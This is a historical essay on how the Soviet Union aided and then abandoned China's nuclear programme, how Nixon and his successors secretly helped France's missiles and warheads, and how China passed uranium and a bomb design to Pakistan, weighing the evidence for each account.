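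Khrushchev and the Chinese leaders quarrelled openly in October 1959, and after that Soviet officials delayed or refused most Chinese requests. In June 1960 Moscow recalled its experts from the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. On 8 July the five specialists in charge of installing equipment at Lanzhou left, and by 23 August all the others in the nuclear industry had gone. They took important blueprints, though some quietly left documents with their Chinese colleagues. Of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete. Another nine had to close for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

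### Why Moscow helped

The historian Victor Gobarev attributes Soviet help to ideology. He describes Khrushchev as the last romantic believer in world revolution, who saw China as his most important ally. Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev traded nuclear technology for Mao's support in Soviet politics and in the communist movement, and stopped when he no longer needed that support.

Shen and Xia's explanation, that Khrushchev gave China weapons help in return for political support, fits 1957 well. Until then his government had resisted Chinese requests for such help. It made a first concession in March, after China had helped it through the crises in Poland and Hungary, and granted almost all of the requests within weeks of Mao backing Khrushchev against his rivals. Solidarity doesn't explain that timing, or why Khrushchev had refused the same ally a year earlier. But Shen and Xia infer the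 bargain from the sequence of events, and cite no document in which Khrushchev states it. Ichikawa, following a Russian historian, dates the promise of the sample bomb to 15 May 1957, before the attempt to remove Khrushchev. That date would greatly weaken the argument if it were right, but the Chinese records of the summer's negotiations support October.

The power struggle explains less about the Soviet offer of 1954. Ichikawa describes a letter from April of that year, six months before Khrushchev's visit to Beijing, in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and the minister in charge of it proposed giving China a reactor and a cyclotron. They wanted to answer American nuclear cooperation with Western Europe and to pool the work of scientists across the socialist countries. They sent the proposal to Georgii Malenkov, the premier and one of Khrushchev's rivals.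 In a second letter they added Poland and Czechoslovakia and pointed out that all three countries had uranium. Khrushchev may well have wanted Mao's goodwill in 1954, but his offer was close to what Soviet officials had already proposed, and much of Eastern Europe soon received similar help.

Kurchatov's first letter also shows that Moscow thought it was risking little at that stage. The equipment could produce at most five grams of plutonium a day, or less than two kilograms a year, while the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about six kilograms.

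### Why it stopped

Khrushchev gave the test-ban talks as his reason in 1959, and he had a real interest in them. The letter warned that if China tested a bomb after a ban, Western governments could blame the Soviet Union and abandon the treaty. But he had wanted a test ban for years while helping China. On 4 April 1958 he had written to Zhou that tests should stop soon, since an agreement would be harder to reach once more countries had nuclear weapons. Twenty days later he promised Zhou the sample bomb. He evidently thought then that he could oppose the spread of nuclear weapons in general and still supply China.

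The Taiwan Strait crisis came between that promise and the withdrawal. Khrushchev's son Sergei later recalled that his father and the minister for the nuclear industry decided to reconsider giving China the sample bomb, reasoning that if relations did not improve, the later China mastered atomic technology the better. His account is a family memoir published decades afterwards, but the delays over the storeroom support it. The Russian diplomat Roland Timerbaev also wrote that Khrushchev feared China would drag him into a war with the United States. Gobarev adds that Khrushchev feared Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union.

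The crisis did not end the aid by itself. On 29 September 1958, about a month after the shelling began, Moscow signed the supplementary agreement that set the timetable for China's nuclear plants. The crisis does seem to have changed Khrushchev's mind about giving Mao a bomb soon, and the test-ban talks gave him a respectable reason to say so. The 1960 recall was part of a wider break, in which Moscow withdrew all its experts from China, including those who had nothing to do with weapons.

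In December 1957, two months after the accord, China publicly supported a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests. In October 1960, after the Soviet specialists had left, its foreign ministry told Chinese missions abroad that China could not agree to Khrushchev's latest disarmament plan. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* treats both positions as part of an exchange in which China gave diplomatic support for technical help. But relations had soured before the help ended. Arkhipov recalled that when Moscow asked in 1959 for China's view on the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chinese replied that they expected the Soviet Union to deliver the equipment for the "final products".

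### How much the aid mattered

In July 1959 Zhou told the heads of the nuclear ministry that the Chinese party's Central Committee had decided to continue alone and planned to develop a bomb in eight years. The programme took the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the institute in charge of weapon design began research on an atomic bomb in early 1960. Lanzhou produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, and on 16 October China exploded a 22-kiloton uranium bomb at Lop Nur in the western desert. Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power two days earlier, and Zhou called the test a farewell firework for him.

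Khrushchev had told Japanese visitors that month that China could build a bomb because the Soviet Union had taught it how and had kept no secrets. Soviet leaders and scientists also claimed that their help had saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an essay in a military journal, rejects the claim, citing Liu and Liu, who found that Moscow had supervised construction of the research reactor but never supplied the initial designs it had promised. They also judged that even after the Soviet withdrawal, China was on course to test a bomb in 1964 or 1965. The essay concludes from this that the programme did not depend on Soviet aid.

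That inference goes too far. By the time China was on course, the Soviet Union had helped it find uranium, trained many of its engineers and brought the Lanzhou plant close to completion. The essay also dates the Soviet departure to June 1959, which leaves out more than a year of further help. Shen and Xia agree with Liu and Liu that deliveries were incomplete, but they conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the agreements it had signed with Moscow. Events at Jiuquan support that conclusion. Soviet help there had not gone beyond the foundations, and China shelved the site, which produced no weapons-grade plutonium until September 1968. Lanzhou had delivered its uranium more than four years earlier, though China had also chosen to put uranium first.

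The figure of 15 years is still hard to believe, since it means China would have needed until about 1979 to build a bomb alone. Chinese scientists finished Lanzhou, made their own fuel and designed a working weapon within about four years of the recall, partly during a famine that killed tens of millions of people. They tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after their first nuclear test. Without Soviet help, China might have needed several more years, but probably not 15.

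The withdrawal also slowed China's program, and the Soviet letter allows a rough estimate of the delay. In June 1959, Soviet experts thought China needed at least two more years to produce material for a bomb, or until mid-1961 at the earliest. China did not produce it until January 1964. If the estimate was sound, the loss of Soviet help delayed China by at most about two and a half years, and the famine and Mao's economic policies caused part of that delay.

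China also had sources of nuclear knowledge other than Moscow. Qian Sanqiang, who ran its main nuclear research institute, had spent over a decade in Paris with the physicists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) repeats a claim that he spent the summer of 1959 in East Germany with Klaus Fuchs, the spy whose arrest had helped end Britain's negotiations with Washington in 1950. Fuchs is said to have explained the design of the Nagasaki bomb to him. The claim comes from a book by two veterans of the American weapons laboratories. If it is true, a former Soviet spy gave China some of what Moscow had just refused to send.

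### A supplier without an ally

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the decision to withhold the sample bomb a "blunder". He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow without any leverage. He was right that Moscow's remaining means of pressure were weak. It could withhold parts and recall its specialists, and after August 1960 it had done both. China had the Lanzhou plant on its own soil and could run it on its own uranium once Chinese engineers had finished it, whereas Britain depends on American servicing for its missiles.

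The Soviet Union might have kept some influence by continuing to help, but the Chinese leaders were wary of depending on Soviet help. Nie wrote to Mao on 3 July 1960 that Soviet pressure might push China towards self-reliance, and he advised asking only lightly for what Moscow still owed. Two weeks later Mao told a party meeting that if Khrushchev had provided advanced technology, "it would have been a difficult debt to repay."

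After the partnership ended, the Soviet Union still knew where China's nuclear facilities were, because its engineers had helped to build them. The Chinese feared that Moscow would attack these facilities, so they built a second weapons design centre at Zitong, partly underground, at a site the Soviet specialists had never seen. The border fighting of 1969 suggests that the fear was reasonable.

Moscow's help also stopped bringing it China's diplomatic support. When Moscow signed a partial test ban with the United States and Britain in 1963, Zhou attacked the treaty as an attempt by large countries to monopolise nuclear weapons. A year later China tested its first bomb, in the atmosphere. By then Moscow could not control how China used its nuclear knowledge, and from 1976 China used some of it to help Pakistan.

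## The United States and France, from refusal to secret help

The 1958 law that let the United States share nuclear weapon secrets with Britain did not cover France, which did not yet have a bomb. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in February 1960, but American governments kept refusing to help its weapons programme for another ten years, until President Richard Nixon began to do so in secret.

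The help stayed secret until 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, published an article based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. American archives later released many of the papers. William Burr (2011) compiled them in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. He gives a longer account in *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, published by the Wilson Center. French law keeps French records closed, so nearly all the evidence comes from American sources.

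### Why Washington refused

President Dwight Eisenhower had some sympathy for France's wish to rely less on American protection, and he would have shared nuclear technology with the French if the Atomic Energy Act had allowed it. Others in his government, including his first secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were uneasy. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 422d Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that his advisers still disagreed about nuclear cooperation with France in late 1959.

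John F. Kennedy firmly opposed giving France nuclear help. Kennedy (1961), in *State Department Telegram 5245 to US Embassy United Kingdom*, told Harold Macmillan that it would shake NATO and be a "major reversal" of American opposition to new nuclear powers. He was most worried about West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. If Washington helped France, he wrote, the likelihood that the Germans would eventually want the bomb would be "significantly increased". The United States could treat Britain as a special case because of their wartime partnership, but a second exception would have made it harder to justify refusing West Germany. Officials also feared that a French force could set off an arms race in Western Europe, or even a nuclear war.

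Lyndon Johnson made the refusal a formal order in April 1964. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) opposed new nuclear forces unless their owners assigned them to NATO on roughly the terms Macmillan had accepted at Nassau. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, had rejected Polaris missiles on similar terms in January 1963. So the United States objected to France having independent control of its nuclear weapons, as well as to France having them at all.

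Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, explained the order to Johnson's national security adviser in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*. He wrote that it was meant to deny France anything that would significantly help it build an independent strategic force, including missiles, and to avoid anything that would identify the United States as a major supplier. Otherwise the government was to treat France like any other ally. The ban also covered advanced computers for weapons design, and the United States put that refusal in writing in an exchange of letters with the French government.

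France did receive some classified information about training, military planning and the operation of delivery systems under a 1961 agreement. The United States suspended the agreement in 1966, when de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command.

### Nixon's reversal

Nixon admired de Gaulle and wanted better relations with France. In April 1969, three months after he took office, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 47* (1969) ordered a study of military relations with France, including "options in the area of nuclear weapons cooperation". The French had not yet asked for anything. In the same month Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, promised the British defence minister that each government would tell the other if France approached it. He didn't tell William Rogers, the new secretary of state.

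In December 1969, the French Armaments Ministry asked the Pentagon for help with its ballistic missiles. It wanted to know how to make them more reliable, guide them by the stars, and build better re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's aide for Europe, was "appalled" that the Pentagon took a month to report the request.

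Georges Pompidou, who had succeeded de Gaulle, met Nixon in Washington on 24 February 1970. He admitted that French missiles might not reach their targets, but he did not quite ask for help. In March Kissinger told Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, to be guided by Nixon's "decision to be forthcoming". The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect that month. Ullman's sources dated the start of the help to 1973, but Burr later dated it to Nixon's decision.

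The decision met resistance inside the government. Laird was willing to help with reliability and re-entry materials but had doubts about star guidance, because it could make French missiles accurate enough to attack Soviet weapons, and other countries might object if they found out. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote "please don't" to Kissinger. He thought aid would hurt relations with Germany and could damage the arms talks with Moscow. Sonnenfeldt did not oppose the help, but he complained that nobody had settled what it was for. He asked whether Washington wanted to raise the French to the British level, lower the British to the French level, or bring both somewhere in between.

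Nixon chose what Kissinger called "minimal aid" in March 1971. The United States would help France to improve the missiles it already had, but not to develop new ones. It would also allow limited help with computers and begin talks on preventing nuclear accidents. Kissinger told Nixon that this was a "political gesture to Paris" that avoided a major change of nuclear policy towards other countries. The State and Defense departments were so slow to tell the French that he had to order them to do it.

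Technical talks began in June 1971 under agreed rules. French engineers sent summaries of their problems, and American engineers replied with advice. The Americans helped with faults in propulsion, navigation, electrical connections and safety, and the French credited them with saving "time and money". The safety talks started a year later, partly because American officials hoped to use them to learn more about the French arsenal.

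### The wider offer of 1973

By July 1972 the French wanted help with their next generation of missiles, smaller warheads and missile submarines. Laird made sure nothing new happened before the presidential election that November. As he left office in early 1973, he told Nixon the programme had reached its limits and that the White House had to decide whether to go further. In March Nixon allowed help in four more areas, including information on Soviet missile defences and on protecting French missiles from the effects of nuclear explosions. This was an interim step while the government reviewed its nuclear policy towards France.

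The departments finished their parts of the review in May, but the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976* notes that no record has surfaced of the senior officials meeting to discuss them. On 1 June, in Iceland, Nixon offered Pompidou help with the French nuclear programme and said it carried no "political price". Nixon therefore seems to have made the important promise before his government had finished considering it, although the review is often treated as the source of the wider help.

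Robert Galley, the French defence minister, came to the United States secretly in July and August 1973. He hoped France could have weapons by 1978 or 1979 that it would otherwise not have until 1984. He asked about missiles with several warheads, underground testing and warhead design. William Hyland, another of Kissinger's aides, pointed out that this kind of help meant "crossing a line" that the earlier help had not crossed.

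### Negative guidance

The Atomic Energy Act made warhead design the hardest request to meet. Kissinger and Galley discussed a way around the Act on 31 August 1973 at Nixon's residence in California. The French called this approach "negative guidance".

French scientists would describe the approaches they were considering, and American scientists would tell them which ones were mistaken or needlessly complicated, without handing over any American designs. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger compares the arrangement to a seminar: "we can critique what you are doing. We can say 'That's the wrong way.'" Galley said that choosing between two methods didn't need congressional approval, and John Foster, the Pentagon's former head of research, who was running the exchanges, agreed.

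Criticising a design is not very different from supplying one. A scientist who has three possible approaches and learns that two are wrong knows as much as if someone had named the third. But the method only helps a recipient who already has good ideas for an American to criticise. Galley made this point in September when he told the Americans that France would not ask how to design a warhead if it had never designed one. He ranked this help first among French needs and offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data to get it.

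The law explains the odd procedure. Before sharing weapon design information with an ally, a president had to put an agreement before Congress and determine that sharing carried no unreasonable risk and that the ally was making "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. France had its own laboratories and test site by 1973, so it might have met the 1958 condition of "substantial progress". It would have been harder to show Congress that a country outside NATO's command was contributing enough. Kissinger preferred to keep the help within limits that did not have to go before Congress, because 1973, when the Senate was investigating the Watergate scandal, was "a bad year".

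It is less clear whether the French ever received negative guidance. In a memo of 24 September 1973, held by the Wilson Center, Sonnenfeldt wrote that the two sides had agreed to it for mid-October. But Scowcroft (1973), in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, told Kissinger that James Schlesinger, the new defence secretary, would go no further without word from him. War broke out in the Middle East on 6 October, and relations with France soon worsened. At the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described the new topics as "essentially dormant". In November 1975 the White House told a French official that it had not authorised help with the warhead trigger, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

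Ullman's interviewees nevertheless told him that American officials had given the French negative guidance, and he thought the collaboration was probably most intense under Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977. The two accounts are compatible if Carter approved what Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, had withheld, but Burr found no document that establishes when negative guidance became available. American scientists may also have given it without any official decision. Ullman's interviewees doubted that anyone really knew what the scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner.

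### Whether officials thought it legal

Schlesinger told Galley on 24 September 1973 that the United States could "probably" give negative guidance without a legal problem, but that it was "a delicate matter". His department was less sure, and didn't want to proceed without a formal decision by the president. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worried him less, rightly, since France counted as a recognised nuclear power, though he thought some people would "frown" if France tested in the atmosphere after receiving American help.

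By 1975 the White House had become more cautious. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Ford that helping with weapon design would require a formal programme and the approval of Congress, and advised against it. This seems to conflict with his assurance to Galley two years earlier that critiquing the French programme needed no such approval. Ford widened the missile help in June 1975 to cover France's next submarine missile. He allowed advice on several warheads that fall on one target, but not on warheads aimed at different targets.

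Another episode that year shows how hard these limits were to enforce. The Pentagon had accepted samples of French re-entry materials, hoping for permission to expose them to a nuclear explosion in Nevada. Ford's guidance ruled this out because of the Atomic Energy Act, although the Pentagon's lawyers saw no conflict with the Act. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt then proposed exposing the samples anyway without telling the French, and Kissinger approved. They warned him that an "overenthusiastic" Pentagon official might pass on the result, since the French needed only confirmation that the material was acceptable. They judged the risk very small because the public was unlikely to find out.

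In his May 1989 article in *Foreign Policy*, Ullman wrote that the cooperation "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* (1989) reported that the administration of George H. W. Bush confirmed the help but denied that it was illegal or even covert, saying that the exchanges were based on the 1961 agreement, which the two countries had revived in 1972 and expanded in 1985. This is a reasonable defence of much of the missile help, but the 1961 agreement did not cover advice on designing warheads. Ullman conceded that the exchanges had mostly avoided weapon design and that much of the technology was unclassified.

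Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear analyst, takes a middle view in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*. He thinks Washington may have violated the spirit of the law, and at times perhaps the letter, and that the 1985 agreement brought the cooperation into line with the law.

### Who was kept from knowing

Both governments took steps to hide the help. The cover story Kissinger prepared for the August meeting was that Galley's plane had been diverted and he had stopped only to pay his respects. Schlesinger planned to keep a single American file, and Galley promised "no written trace." In France, only two or three people were to deal with the Americans on warheads, and they were to tell colleagues that what they learned came from French tests.

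Some of this secrecy was ordinary protection of military information, but much of it was meant to keep the two governments' own officials from knowing. Kissinger ran the programme as Nixon's adviser and told Galley to keep it from the State Department, whose staff did not know about the July and August visits. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew about the safety talks, and Kissinger intended to tell a few members about the help with underground tests, but nothing else. Sonnenfeldt and Lord reported to Kissinger in *Briefing Memorandum From the Counselor (Sonnenfeldt)* that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who succeeded Pompidou in 1974, also wanted to keep the programme from his prime minister and foreign minister.

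Burr thinks the White House also feared requests for similar help from other allies, and awkward questions about whether the United States had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in good faith. The Americans promised the French not to tell third parties about the safety talks, but they briefed the British.

Tertrais attributes the secrecy to the stories the two countries told about themselves, that the United States opposed proliferation and that France had built its bomb alone. He argues that the cooperation did not contradict American policy, because France already had nuclear weapons and the treaty recognised them. The cooperation was consistent with the treaty, but Johnson's 1964 order was still in force and officials were still applying it. After Kissinger had promised sympathetic consideration, a French buyer ordered an advanced American computer for weapons design, and officials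 in three agencies balked because their written instructions forbade the sale. IBM also protested, since the government had consistently told it that such sales were banned. Formally lifting the ban would have meant explaining why the policy had changed, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt could offer "no obvious rationale".

### What Washington wanted and what it got

Nixon asked for nothing in return for his offer, but Kissinger expected something. He told Schlesinger in September 1973 that "the real quid pro quo is the basic orientation of French policy". He wanted France to be strong, friendly to the United States and not drifting towards neutrality. He also wanted to stop the European Community from uniting against American interests, and he thought rivalry between France and Britain over nuclear weapons would help. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 17 August 1973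 records him calling the French programme "a totally cynical exercise" and proposing to give Galley only "tidbits". A week earlier he had said he wanted to make Galley "drool".

This gave Kissinger a different kind of control from the kind the United States had over Britain. France insisted on making its own missiles, and the United States could not take back advice it had given, so his leverage came from help he had not yet given. In February 1975 he told Schlesinger that they had to "dribble this out".

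The tactic worked poorly. During the October 1973 war in the Middle East, France and other European countries opposed American policy, and Kissinger complained that they had behaved like "hostile powers". Washington warned Galley that French policy was removing the basis for the earlier understandings, and in early 1974 it delayed new projects and slowed existing ones. Pompidou thought the Americans had broken their word. His foreign minister later told the American ambassador that this "great disappointment" had seriously affected Pompidou's attitude in his last year.

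Relations improved under Giscard. In late 1974 France offered $100 million to settle American claims over the bases it had closed in 1966, and in December Ford agreed to widen the nuclear help. Laird had suggested linking the two, but the released papers don't show that anyone did. NATO also recognised in 1974 that the French force contributed to the alliance's security, but the programme was partly frozen at the time, so this is weak evidence that the United States had gained anything in return for its help. France did not return to NATO's military command until 2009.

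The French gained more measurable benefits. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, written in May 1976, Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger, estimated that timely American help could save France three to five years. But he argued for caution. He thought that holding back might do more to draw France closer to NATO, and he worried that Communists might enter a French government and gain access to American secrets. Kissinger dismissed the memo as "a cover-your-ass operation", and Ford kept the programme going. The State Department's historians found no final version of the review that Rumsfeld had requested.

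Washington did not use the help to restrain French nuclear exports either. In December 1974 Sonnenfeldt and Winston Lord, the State Department's head of policy planning, advised against trading the help directly for French cooperation on export rules, partly because France had its own reasons to oppose proliferation. In March 1976 Kissinger pressed Paris over its plan to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The French foreign minister replied that he saw no reason not to sign the agreements that week, and called the American campaign against French nuclear exports "tendentious".

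## China and Pakistan, from 1976

In mid-1976, while Kissinger was pressing Paris to drop its sale of a plutonium plant to Pakistan, Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, met the dying Mao Zedong and, by one Pakistani account, agreed with him to exchange nuclear technology. According to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*, Bhutto told Kissinger about the meeting in August but avoided anything sensitive. Kissinger was worried about plutonium at the time, but the exchange with China concerned uranium.

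Most of the detail comes from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory. Khan was working for a Dutch company that made centrifuges when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. He offered Bhutto his services and took the designs home. Pakistan detained him in January 2004 for selling nuclear technology abroad. Around that time he wrote several accounts of his work, including an 11-page narrative for Pakistani intelligence and a letter to his wife. The British journalist Simon Henderson later gave copies to the Washington Post. *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes* (Smith and Warrick, November 2009) described them, and the U.S. Department of Defense (2009) reprinted the full article in a press digest.

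### The exchange as Khan described it

Mao died in September 1976, and Khan went to Beijing for the funeral with two other Pakistani officials. Over several days he explained to three senior men in China's nuclear weapons programme how European centrifuges could help China enrich uranium.

China enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion at its Lanzhou plant, which Soviet engineers had helped to build. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas very fast. The molecules with heavier uranium move towards the wall, leaving a slightly higher share of uranium-235 near the centre. Each stage enriches the uranium more than a diffusion stage does, and centrifuges use far less electricity.

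Khan wrote that Chinese experts began to visit his laboratory regularly and that Pakistani teams helped to "put up a centrifuge plant" at Hanzhong in central China. He counted 135 planeloads of machines, valves, gauges and other equipment. In return China sent 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, which Pakistan was struggling to make for itself. Khan's letter to his wife listed 10 tons of natural uranium gas and 5 tons already enriched to 3 per cent. The enriched gas was especially valuable because enriching uranium to 3 per cent takes more than half the work of reaching weapons grade.

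By the early 1980s General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, feared that Israel or India would bomb Pakistan's nuclear sites. He sent Khan and a general to Beijing to borrow enough highly enriched uranium for a few weapons. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's leader, approved the request. Chinese soldiers in Urumqi, in western China, packed 50 one-kilogram ingots of the uranium into five lead-lined boxes, and the Pakistanis flew them to Islamabad in a military transport plane. Khan estimated that this was enough for two weapons.

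With the uranium, China sent Pakistan a blueprint for a simple bomb it had already tested. This was the kind of help that Khrushchev had promised Mao and then withheld. Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Post that he knew of no other case in which a nuclear power had given a country without the bomb highly enriched uranium for military use.

Khan says his laboratory stored the Chinese uranium until 1985, by which time it had made a few bombs from its own uranium. He then asked the Chinese whether they wanted theirs back. They answered that the loan "was now to be considered as a gift", in gratitude for Pakistani help, and the laboratory shaped the uranium into cores for two more weapons.

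### How far the evidence supports him

Pakistan's official position was that Khan had sold nuclear secrets on his own, and he wanted to show that generals and politicians had approved his foreign dealings. Arms Control Wonk's *Leaks and Motives of AQ Khan* (2010) criticized newspapers for treating a story about domestic Pakistani politics as news about other countries. Khan was boastful, but his quarrel was with the Pakistani army, so he had little reason to invent a Chinese gift. The Post independently confirmed that the documents were authentic and corroborated much of their content through interviews in Pakistan and elsewhere.

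Pakistan's foreign ministry called the story "baseless", according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009). China's foreign ministry would not discuss Khan's specific claims. It said that China, as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1992, strictly opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the events Khan described had ended seven years before China joined.

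The evidence is strongest for the transfer of the weapon design, since American officials had drawings of it by 1982 and a copy turned up in Libya two decades later. American documents also mention Chinese help with enrichment. The uranium transfer is harder to confirm. Fred McGoldrick, a State Department non-proliferation official in the Reagan and Clinton administrations, said that the US government learned of both the design and the uranium in the 1980s. Other officials told the Post that particles on nuclear-related materials from Pakistan had characteristics of the Chinese bomb programme. But the declassified American papers do not describe the Urumqi flight, so Khan's account is still the main evidence for the weight of the cargo and how it travelled.

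Pakistani accounts also disagree about the date. Khan put the journey in mid-1982, but Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, dated it to 1981 in his book *Eating Grass* (2012). *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (Milan, 2017) quotes the passage. The brigadier wrote that Zia acted after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and an accident wrecked Pakistani centrifuges, both in 1981. He identified the design as CHIC-4, the Western label for the device in China's fourth nuclear test, in 1966.

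An American document slightly favours the earlier date. On 4 June 1982 a CIA official noted new evidence of "significant" Chinese help with Pakistan's weapon design, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. If the blueprint came with the uranium, as both Pakistani accounts say, a flight in mid-1982 would be rather late to explain this evidence. But China may have shared design information before it sent the uranium, so the date remains uncertain.

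Khan wrote in one document that a Chinese minister "had gifted" the uranium, and in another that China first lent it and made it a gift in 1985. The disagreement over whether it was a loan is smaller than it looks, because the first account could be a shortened version of the second.

Khan's claim that Pakistan had several bombs of its own by 1985 is more doubtful. Burr (2013), in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, judges that Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987. If Burr is right, the Chinese uranium may have gone into Pakistan's first weapons, and Khan understated how much his country needed it.

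### Why China helped

China and India fought a border war in 1962, and Pakistan and India fought over Kashmir in 1965. When the United States stopped arming both sides in the 1965 war, China became Pakistan's main supplier of weapons. Pakistan also helped China. By 1968 it had apparently let the Chinese examine its American F-104 fighters, in breach of its agreement with the Pentagon, and it later carried messages between Beijing and the Nixon White House.

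India's test in 1974 gave China a reason to go further. A Pakistani bomb would force India to divide its attention between two nuclear neighbours, at little risk to China. In 1991 Chinese officials described Pakistan's programme to American diplomats as essentially defensive and as a "check" on Indian "hegemonism". At an arms control conference the next year, some Chinese participants argued that nuclear weapons had kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting, so other rivals should have the same chance. The National Security Archive (2004), which published American reports of these exchanges, notes that this was a minority view at the conference but thinks it may have been close to the view of the officials who had supported helping Pakistan.

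China also wanted the centrifuges, but its rivalry with India probably better explains how the exchange began. American intelligence analysts wrote in January 1983 that China had given "verbal consent" in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a nuclear explosive, and a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology. Khan did not bring his stolen designs home until after the 1974 consent. The centrifuges may explain why China went from a hedged promise to sending a planeload of uranium. This order of events is tentative because the evidence for 1974 is a short passage in a heavily censored estimate.

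China did not give this kind of help to everyone who asked. It sold uranium and heavy water, which some reactors need, to Argentina and South Africa without requiring inspections, mainly to earn foreign currency. The 1983 analysts did not conclude that China wanted nuclear weapons to spread, and they thought Pakistan might be a special case because of the alliance. Official Chinese doctrine did not make the country's intentions clear. Beijing said it would not help others get the bomb, but it also called the Non-Proliferation Treaty an unequal bargain and held that every state had the right to build nuclear weapons by its own efforts.

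### What Washington knew

In the 1960s, State Department analysts wondered whether China would help Pakistan get the bomb and judged Beijing "cautious and indecisive" on the subject. American officials became more certain over the following years.

| Date | What American officials wrote or said |
|---|---|
| July 1977 | Secretary of State Cyrus Vance: China is starting to offer fuel services and technical help for Pakistan's Karachi reactor |
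| September 1979 | Charles Van Doren, an arms control official: China is probably not helping the weapons programme |
| December 1979 | CIA review: the evidence points to cooperation, but its "precise nature and extent" is uncertain |
| June 1982 | CIA note: new evidence, apparently from British intelligence, shows "significant" Chinese help, at least with weapon design |
| December 1982 | Arthur Hummel, ambassador in Beijing: the Chinese refuse to say unequivocally that they are not helping |
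| January 1983 | Intelligence estimate: China may have supplied "a fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information" |
| June 1983 | State Department paper: China has helped with the production of bomb material, and possibly with weapon design |

Burr found that the U.S. government had no hard evidence of Chinese design help at the time of the 1979 review. Deccan Chronicle's *CIA in 1970s knew about Sino-Pak nuclear cooperation* therefore goes too far in reporting that the CIA knew of this help by the late 1970s. Officials were confident of it by mid-1983, seven years after Bhutto met Mao and at least a year after the uranium reached Islamabad.

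US officials had already raised the matter with both governments. In October 1982 General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, showed Zia drawings of weapon designs that reflected Chinese influence. Zia answered that Pakistan's enemies must have made them up, and he gave his "word of honor" that it would not develop a nuclear weapon. After an earlier meeting, Walters had concluded that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. McGoldrick recalled that US officials confronted the Chinese too, "and they denied it."

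### Why Washington did not punish either of them

President Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan twice in the late 1970s over its efforts to make bomb material. The second cut, in spring 1979, applied the Symington amendment, which barred aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology without accepting full inspections. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being".

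Deng claimed in the same talks that China opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme, and he advised Brown not to mention it to the Pakistanis. According to Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*, he also urged the Americans to give Pakistan more money and arms. China was therefore helping Pakistan build a bomb while persuading the United States to overlook it.

Reagan offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years, partly in the hope that a well-armed Pakistan would not want nuclear weapons. Congress waived the Symington amendment to allow the aid. Among other limits, the administration told Zia not to assemble or test a weapon and, from 1984, not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent. In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that Zia had broken the 5 per cent limit and "lied to us again". He wanted to make Zia choose between the aid and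 the enrichment programme, but the State Department did not take up the idea.

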